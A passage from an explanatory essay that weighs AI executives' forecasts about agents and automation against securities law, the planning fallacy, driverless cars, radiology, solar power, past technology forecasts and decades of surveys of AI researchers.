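The Act covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in 2025, so the Act does not explain the boldest predictions of that year. Altman and Amodei still took little legal risk, because members of the public couldn't buy shares directly from either company. A private investor who sued for fraud would have had to show that she relied on a false statement made knowingly or recklessly, which would be hard to do with a sentence about what "companies" in general "may" experience.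 Zuckerberg runs a listed company, so the safe harbour could cover his forecast about Meta's code.

The Act also excludes a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic's prospectus had no such protection, which may be one reason for its careful wording. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* counts about 94 pages of risks. In the filing, Anthropic claims the fastest business adoption of any technology in history and warns that it does not expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates".

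In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides facts that undermine it. Writing "we believe" can therefore give a company some legal protection as well as mark a statement as opinion.

Other rules limit what a company can say before it sells shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft filing, it cited one of these rules and added little except that it had not set a price or a number of shares. An executive who becomes more cautious around a share sale may be following a lawyer's advice rather than expressing a new view of AI.

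### What defenders of the leaders can reply

Insiders see models that nobody else has used. The model that wrote the manuscripts of October 2026, for example, was still unreleased. An outsider who had tried only the public products in 2025 had less reason than Altman to expect new mathematics the following year.

Inside knowledge mostly helps with predicting what AI models will be able to do. An AI laboratory's staff know about their next model months ahead, but they have no advance information about how a hospital's purchasing department will react to that model. Inside knowledge also didn't help Amodei with a question about his own company's code, even though Anthropic could have counted the lines.

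Sceptics have incentives too. Marcus has readers who come to him for criticism of AI, and they would probably be less interested in a column saying the technology had worked as promised. A critic also loses little by being wrong about one model, because he can be right about the next. According to thezvi, Marcus wrote that there was no "chance in hell" of Anthropic meeting its financial projections. If Marcus meant that literally, he should be willing to bet on it at very long odds, and thezvi offered to take the other side.

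Punishing forecasters for every miss would also make the record worse. A writer at Redwood worried that his own criticism would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and said he would praise those who made clear ones. Amodei's forecast was wrong, but it was specific enough for critics to measure the error.

### Telling bias from honest error

Biased forecasters and honest optimists both predict dates that are too early, so counting misses can't distinguish them. It helps to compare executives' forecasts with those of people who have nothing to sell. In METR's trial with experienced programmers, outside economists and machine-learning experts expected AI to cut working time by nearly 40%, but the work took longer with AI. Some of the overestimates on Taylor's list also came from pseudonymous commentators with no AI company to promote. Honest people often make this mistake,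 so an executive who makes it isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

A company's spending is better evidence of what it believes than its public statements are. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A company that privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign them. But the contracts also give Anthropic a reason to keep investors confident, and they don't show that its CEO, Dario Amodei, believed any particular date. In an interview, he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed why Anthropic wasn't buying even more computing power if human-level AI was so close.

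How forecasters behave after a miss is the most revealing evidence that outsiders can already see. An honest optimist should sometimes report his own misses before his critics do. Altman has admitted that AI leaders were too ambitious about timelines. Amodei called his prediction about code "absolutely true" when it probably wasn't, which troubled Redwood more than the original forecast did. Amodei also told Patel that the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin may be fair for a ten-year forecast, but it makes a six-month forecast almost impossible to get wrong.

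Internal company documents would be the best evidence of whether executives believed their own predictions. If Anthropic's hiring plan in March 2025 assumed that AI would write 90% of its code by September, Amodei's error was honest, but if it assumed 50%, he was telling the public something that his own managers didn't believe. Outsiders rarely see such documents unless a lawsuit forces a company to produce them. A company could settle the question by giving its internal forecasts, with dates and probabilities, to an independent auditor to publish after the deadlines.

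## Comparing with earlier technologies

AI executives, students writing essays and governments building railways all name dates that turn out to be too early. Psychologists named this habit the planning fallacy decades before anyone promised an AI agent. Records from other fields can show how far work tends to overrun a confident forecast, but the estimate depends heavily on which field the forecaster chooses.

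### The planning fallacy

People often underestimate how long a task will take even though they know that similar tasks took longer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on how people schedule their work.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 33.9 days, and the average thesis took 55.5, or 64% longer. About 30% finished in the time they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, which was still about a week too short.

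The students knew about their earlier delays but made little use of them when making predictions. Buehler and colleagues found that people predict by picturing the steps of their plan and explain past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant. For example, a student whose last essay was late because her laptop broke is probably right that it won't break again, but she doesn't leave time for other problems.

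The planning fallacy can help explain why executives are too optimistic about their own products, but not why outsiders are, because people did not underestimate how long other people's tasks would take. The economists who overestimated AI's help in METR's trial, for example, had no plan of their own.

### Choosing what to compare with

Kahneman often described a team he belonged to in the 1970s, which was writing a school course on decision-making. The members' estimates of the remaining time centred on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on school courses how similar teams had done. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was also about two years. The team needed eight more years to finish.

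The expert's answer contained a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the method that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later built on this idea. The forecaster collects similar projects, works out how often each length or cost occurred, and decides where the new project belongs in that range.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, uses a simpler version. He compares the predicted and actual costs of many past projects and adds the usual overrun to the new estimate. In guidance for the British government in 2004, he calculated that a rail project's budget had to be raised by 40% to have an even chance of covering the final cost, and by 57% to have an 80% chance.

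The difficult step is choosing the reference class. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give average cost overruns of 157% for the Olympic Games, 120% for nuclear power stations, 73% for IT projects, 16% for roads and 1% for solar farms. A company that has budgeted $1 million to introduce AI agents would expect to spend $1.73 million if the project is a typical IT project. If an agent is more like a solar panel, a standard product that the buyer installs many times, the original budget could be nearly right.

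No formula can settle which comparison is better. A narrow class of past projects may have only three members, while a broad one may include projects that have little in common with the new one. The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises people to ignore everything special about their own project. This works well for kitchen renovations and theses, but it would have been bad advice for someone forecasting the price of computer memory in 1970. A careful forecaster tries several classes and reports how much the resulting forecasts differ.

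An obvious comparison for AI agents is earlier machines that were supposed to do a skilled person's whole job, such as driverless cars and radiology software. These examples are famous partly because the forecasts about them failed, so they are better evidence of what causes delays than of how common delays are.

### Driverless cars

In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. Tesla did not make the drive that year. At the end of 2025, eight years after the deadline, a Tesla owner said his car had made a similar drive, from Los Angeles to South Carolina, while he sat behind the wheel ready to take over.

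Musk made a larger promise in April 2019, that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road in 2020. The company started a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), Musk said that October that the Austin fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke only of doubling it. He had also named six more cities for 2025, but Tesla's robotaxis reached none of them.

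On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel. He promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and for some he also gave a latest year.

| Event | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
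| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had something close in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
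| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | No city has plans for it |

Brooks also keeps a chart of twenty predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had deadlines of 2025 or earlier, and he says none of those came true, even late. His own record is far better, but he chose a safer kind of prediction, such as "no earlier than 2028", which comes true even if the event never happens. Where he also named a latest year, he has sometimes been too optimistic. For example, he expected more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026.

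The first row of the table is the hardest to grade. Brooks admits that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has a service that "looks and feels like" the one he described, eight years before the date he gave. He doesn't count it because people in a control room help the cars when they have trouble. Most passengers would say he was wrong. To his credit, he does count services with remote helpers when he grades the 50-city prediction, even though this makes it harder for him to be right.

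Waymo's use of human helpers also shows which parts of a taxi driver's job have been slow to automate. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm, and there were so many requests at once that waiting cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo also pays people about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which taxi drivers do without anyone thinking of it as part of driving. Paying these helpers reduces the money the company saves by not employing drivers.

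Approval delayed some companies more than others. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets for causing traffic jams, getting in the way of emergency crews and injuring some bystanders. A car from Cruise, a General Motors company that was once Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian along the road after another vehicle hit her. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

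In a mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks expected Waymo to reach its ten cities by the end of the year. Waymo had cut back its freeway driving in May after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars caused an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was running a much smaller service. Tesla's robotaxis still had a human driver in the car or in another car close behind.

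How late driverless taxis were depends on the forecast. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, so a forecast of "a driverless taxi by 2020" came true. A forecast that most Americans could call one has still not come true. Tesla was late because its cars could not yet drive without someone watching them. Waymo solved most of the driving years ago, but has since had to repeat the work in each city and pay for the tasks its cars can't do.

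### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Radiology software arrived quickly. In 2017, researchers at Stanford reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the radiologists they tested it against. In a 2025 article for the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa counted more than 700 radiology programs that American regulators had cleared.

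Radiologists prospered anyway. Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses a lot of AI, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

Regulators had cleared many programs, so approval was not the main obstacle, at least for software that assists a doctor. Limited capability caused part of the delay. A program that does well on one hospital's scans often does worse on another's, and most look for only a few conditions. If the software finds no pneumonia, someone still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib.

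Most of the delay came from radiologists' work other than interpreting images. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time on interpretation and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans. Software that halved interpretation time would therefore save 18% of their working day. If the number of scans and the rest of their work both grew by 5% a year, that saving would be gone in about four years. Faster reading can also encourage doctors to order more scans.

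Hinton judged an unfamiliar job by its most visible task. The planning fallacy can't explain his error, because radiology was not his project. He described his mistake fairly in 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Following his advice would also have done harm. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2017, almost no new ones would have qualified from 2022 onwards, during a shortage. Employers who stop hiring juniors because they expect AI agents to do the work take a similar risk.

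### How often technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have graded long lists of forecasts, which can give a success rate where two famous cases can't. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade, on a five-point scale, 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" to appear by 2000. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten senior US Army scientists grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. They also summarise a study by Fye and colleagues (2013) of forecasts that named a particular year.

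| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | An average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to ten years ahead | The event came close to the named year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Eleven or more years ahead | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20 to 30 years ahead | A tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental use, anywhere in the world | 76% |

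The gap between 14% and 76% is due more to the tests than to the forecasters. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as "close" if its error was within 30% of the time between the forecast and its predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 about 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026, so a technology that arrived in 2010 would count as a failure. Kott and Perconti accepted any year up to 2020 and required only one working prototype. They chose this test because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment. Their 76% is therefore the success rate of forecasts about what technology could do. A forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 would have passed the same test.

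The scientists graded the forecasts in 2018 at the latest, so a few that their number counts as misses could still have come true before the deadline. The list also contains opposite predictions, such as one that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no aircraft would, so some of its predictions were bound to be right.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early. This is evidence against the view that all technology forecasts are too optimistic. The optimism among AI leaders may be specific to people who promote their own products, or to the forecasts that journalists repeat.

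Accuracy also varied widely by field. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. Albright suggested that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. The economist John Kay similarly argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who had projected past progress forward would have expected too much from transport, new materials and medicines, and too little only from electronics.

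AI agents process information, so this record is encouraging for claims about what they will be able to do, but less so for Altman's prediction about what companies will produce. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical experts' predictions were little more accurate than other people's.

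Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks this means they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to appear, because they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one, or 83%, so the first list must have been above that. If they gave each innovation a 92% chance and 45% appeared, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.08² + 0.55 × 0.92², or about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

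### How grading changes the result

Dan Luu, a software engineer, found that only four of the 59 predictions he could grade by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had come true, or 7%. He was grading a list that Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, had cited as evidence that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time. Diamandis reached that number by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu gave two other well-known futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, 3% and 10%.

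Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached a more favourable verdict in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of the total, and scored how difficult each prediction had been. Among predictions for at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

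Some of the disagreement is about different people, but a good deal of it is about grading. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Luu points out that Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages. Luu leaves out only the ambiguous ones and counts a near miss as a miss. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 40 were right, 20 were near misses, 15 were ambiguous and 25 were wrong:

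- Without the near misses and the ambiguous ones, the rate is 40 out of 65, or 62%.
- With the near misses as failures, it is 40 out of 85, or 47%.
- With the near misses as successes, it is 60 out of 85, or 71%.

None of these is a lie. But a reader who sees only "62%" doesn't know that a third of the predictions have disappeared.

Vague wording gives graders even more freedom. Arb marked a statement that something "may well" happen as correct, but Luu would have thrown it out because no event could have proved it wrong. According to Muehlhauser, the experts in Albright's study largely agreed about "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" and disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kott and Perconti's results also depend on the test used. Of their 81 forecasts, 73% earned more than half marks, 81% earned at least half, and 89% pointed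 to an area of research that still looked promising.

Luu's strictness has its own problems. A group of volunteers once graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, and Luu says that only three had an average grade that rounds to "true". Karnofsky's figure of 12% came from adding up all the votes. Luu is right that this gives extra weight to the predictions that more people graded. But if four volunteers chose "true" and a fifth chose "false", the average would round to "weakly true", so under his method a prediction needs nearly unanimous votes to be graded "true". He also gives a prediction that came true a year late the same mark as one that will never come true.

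Drawing on many old predictions, *Futurism's Track Record* argues that futurists were fairly good at judging what would be possible, but set their dates too early and were poor at foreseeing social consequences. This roughly fits most of these studies. The essay also argues that respectable opinion almost always badly underestimated what would become possible.

### Solar power, which came early

The experts who forecast solar power made the opposite mistake and underestimated its growth. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. Greenpeace, which many people considered unrealistic, had forecast 921 gigawatts by 2030, but the world already had more than 1,400 by the end of 2023.

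Forecasts of the price were just as inaccurate. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Solar power that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it cost $20.

A simple rule would have predicted solar prices better than the forecasters did. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. Going from 23 to 1,400 gigawatts takes about six doublings, and 0.8⁶ is 0.26, so the rule gives a fall of about three-quarters. The forecasters could see this trend in 2009, but they built many of their models on the assumption that it would soon slow down.

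SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks had made no prediction about Falcon 9 launches, but he writes that he didn't foresee so many. He had, however, been right to doubt most of Musk's other dates.

Solar panels spread quickly partly because their electricity runs a fridge just as a coal plant's does, so customers had nothing new to learn and no output to check. Like solar panels, AI agents are cheap for their makers to copy, and each new version tends to do more for the same money. But they work more like radiology software, because someone usually has to check their output and do the parts of the job they can't. Solar power is therefore a reasonable comparison for forecasting the price of agents, and radiology for forecasting when they will take over a whole job.

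## Comparing with seventy years of AI timelines

Since the 1950s, researchers have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence, so recent AI forecasts can be compared with earlier ones. Most of the earlier forecasts concern a much harder milestone than the one Altman described, but one of the best known was about the workforce.

### Early forecasts

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes its central conjecture, that every feature of intelligence can "in principle" be described so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". The conjecture sets no date for this. The proposal's only deadline was for the workshop, where the organisers hoped to make a "significant advance"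 on some of the problems in one summer, a goal too vague to grade.

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would pass what is now called the Turing test 30% of the time (cited in Armstrong and Sotala, 2012, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*). In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell which is which. No machine met Turing's standard by 2000.

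In 1965 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing "any work a man can do". His prediction is still unfulfilled in 2026, more than forty years after its 1985 deadline, since AI agents fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

People kept making forecasts like Simon's after his failed. Armstrong and Sotala also cite a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and other "thinking professions" within a decade.

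### Michie's poll

Not everyone in the field was as optimistic as Simon, as a 1972 poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie showed. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI how many years it would take to build computers with "intelligence at adult human level".

In the figures that Müller and Bostrom reprint, nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. These add up to 62, not 100, so either many people didn't answer or the figures are counts of people rather than percentages. Either way, 40% of those who answered (25 out of 62) expected to wait more than fifty years, and only 29% expected to wait twenty years or less.

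By 2022, fifty years after the 1972 poll, no computer had the general intelligence of an adult. The 40% of respondents who answered "more than fifty years" were right, and the other 60% or so were too early, even though the typical respondent was much more cautious than Simon.

The poll's timing may have made the answers more cautious. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, an attack on the field's ambitions, in the same year, and a critical report to the British government followed in 1973.

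By 2006 forecasts were even more pessimistic. At a conference for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, a question worded much like the 1955 proposal. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. The participants included all the surviving members of the original workshop.

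### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Polls like these were rare, so most of the record consists of what individuals chose to publish. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year by these rules:

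- For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "2020 to 2035" became 2027.
- If the predictor named a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- For a survey, he took the median respondent's answer.
- If the predictor gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

Some predictions were ambiguous, so he had to guess what they meant. If someone wrote "within thirty years" in 2000, they could have meant a range, which he would record as its midpoint, 2015, or an end date of 2030. His guess could therefore move a prediction by 15 years.

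Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 dates, or 36%, were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The rest were widely scattered, and predictions from the same period often differed by fifty years. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, which suggests that people were still choosing dates in the same way. The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

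The paper concluded that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. Of 62 "expert" predictions, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, against 39% of 33 "non-expert" ones. But *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this comparison came from a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert, only one for how the person had reached the prediction. In that column, exactly 62 entries were labeled "expert authority", which meant that the prediction was based on unexplained expert judgment, whether the predictor's own or someone else's.

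An AI researcher who explained his reasoning could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Kurzweil and Brooks were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the predictor's occupation:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
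|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build general AI gave early dates about twice as often as other AI researchers did, and their dates resemble those of futurists, though the groups are small. Most of the dates haven't arrived yet, so we can't tell which group is more accurate. But the difference is a reason to check which kind of expert made a prediction. Papers as recent as 2026 still repeat the original finding that experts' and non-experts' predictions are indistinguishable.

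The difference between the groups is probably a selection effect, since someone who thinks general AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career trying to build it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that asking a group selected for its optimism makes the median date about two decades earlier, and that using voluntary public statements instead of surveys makes it earlier by less than another decade. These figures are rough guesses, but both biases apply when the head of an AI company makes a prediction in a blog post.

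Armstrong and Sotala also argue, independently of the spreadsheet, that experts predict well when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who forecasts human-level AI for 2040 has to wait most of a career to find out.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts reduces the selection effect by writing to every researcher it can reach who has published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whatever their opinions. It has asked nearly the same questions four times. The main one is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below for its surveys come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest results, and the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according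 to 1,580 researchers*.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Event | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 (Michie) | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 | 50 |
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 (AI Impacts) | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 (AI Impacts) | 738 | The same | 2059 | 37 |
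| 2023 (AI Impacts) | 2,778 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 (AI Impacts) | 1,580 | The same | 2042 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an earlier date than the AI Impacts survey of 2016. Müller and Bostrom asked about an event that is easier to achieve, and 115 of their 170 respondents had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised. The median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the 29 highly cited AI researchers who replied. The mean of all the answers was 2081, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised it.

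The date in the AI Impacts series changed most between 2022 and 2023, moving 12 years closer in 14 months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, which could explain part of the change.

AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, a month before Altman's post, so they had not seen the agents of 2025. About 10% of those invited replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Including more of them would probably have produced an earlier date.

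A low response rate doesn't necessarily distort the result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the invitations were vague about the topic and respondents were paid so that people without strong views would also take part. In 2023, when 15% replied, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. The *FAQ* also calls the forecasts "rough estimates", which is fair because no data can confirm or refute them yet.

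### Is AI always twenty years away?

Published predictions have often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, which gives some basis to the old joke that it is always twenty years away. But nearly two-thirds of the dates that Armstrong coded were outside that range. AI Impacts found only weak evidence of a tendency to say "about twenty years", and little evidence that a bias causes it.

The joke that AI is always twenty years away does not describe the surveys accurately. Michie's respondents typically said fifty years, most of the voters in 2006 said more than fifty years or never, and AI Impacts' respondents said 45 years in 2016. If AI were always twenty years away, the expected date would move one year later every year. In AI Impacts' surveys, it moved 19 years earlier over the eight years after 2016. The expected wait did pass twenty years, as it fell from 24 years to 18.

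All three revisions were towards earlier dates, which could be a sign that researchers are slow to learn from progress. If they used all the evidence they had, nobody could predict whether their next date would be earlier or later. But three revisions aren't strong evidence, because if earlier and later were equally likely, all three would go the same way one time in four.

The joke is also a bad reason to dismiss a new forecast. Simon's prediction failed because machines in 1985 could do very little of people's work, but an employer in 2026 can test what an agent does. The history does justify a wide range of dates, since well-informed people have disagreed by decades whenever they have been asked.

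### Every task or every job

AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. The long gap between the two dates in 2023 was not a one-off:

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A 25-year-old who started work in 2026 would be 41 in 2042, in the middle of her career, and 97 in 2098, decades after she retired.

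AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked what machines could do, for both tasks and occupations, not what employers would adopt. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every task in an accountant's job, or anyone else's, so on these definitions the date for occupations shouldn't be later. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make a long gap reasonable if the survey had asked about adoption.

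Differences between respondents can't explain the gap either, because AI Impacts randomly assigns people to versions of its questions. The wording must therefore make a large difference. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, but they think the definitions and question framing contribute.

There are at least two plausible explanations. People asked about tasks may picture writing, coding and analysis, and overlook work they would remember if asked about an occupation, such as meeting clients, fixing the printer and helping colleagues. Hinton made a similar mistake about radiology. Alternatively, people asked about occupations may think of laws, unions and customers who prefer a human, even though the question is only about feasibility. The later date would then include some of the delay in deployment.

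Both explanations are reasons not to use 2042 as a forecast for the workforce. If the task question makes people forget parts of a job, 2042 is too early even as a forecast of capability. If the occupation question makes people think about adoption, 2098 is closer to what an employer wants to know, although the survey didn't ask about adoption. The 2098 date is also a poor guide to the first jobs agents might take over, because it covers every occupation and so depends on the hardest one to automate.

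Smaller changes in wording matter too. AI Impacts asks some people for the year when an event reaches a given probability and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so these dates are not precise to within a year or two.

The median dates are not entirely reassuring, because respondents to the same surveys also saw some chance of much earlier dates. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2037. Researchers whose median was mid-century still thought that something far beyond Altman's prediction might happen within a few years.

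### Milestones that have come due

Some forecasts of narrower tasks can already be graded, though the long-range dates can't yet. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a clothes-shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

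In an older survey, from 2009, researchers asked 21 participants at a conference on general AI when a machine would pass an exam for nine-year-olds. The median answer in Müller and Bostrom's summary was 2030. GPT-4 was close to human experts on much harder exam questions in 2023, so this forecast was also too late, by at least seven years, even though the participants were among the most optimistic people in the field.

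The 2023 survey may also have been too cautious about software. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on its results, reports that the surveyed researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. Coding agents could probably do both by early 2026, judging by METR's time horizons. This doesn't show that the researchers were badly calibrated, because a 50% chance by 2028 includes the chance that it happens sooner.

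Only the physical task came late, which fits the record of older technology forecasts. These are all single tasks, but the 2016 survey also included some occupations, with median dates of 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail and 2053 for surgery. The truck-driving forecast comes due first, and to grade it fairly, a judge should decide before then whether a driverless truck on a few motorway routes counts.

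## Comparing with forecasters whose predictions are scored

Executives and futurists seldom expect anyone to score their predictions. People who enter forecasting tournaments, however, state their probabilities in advance and accept someone else's rule for deciding what happened. These forecasters have often underestimated AI, which is the opposite of the executives' mistake.

### The tournament of 2022

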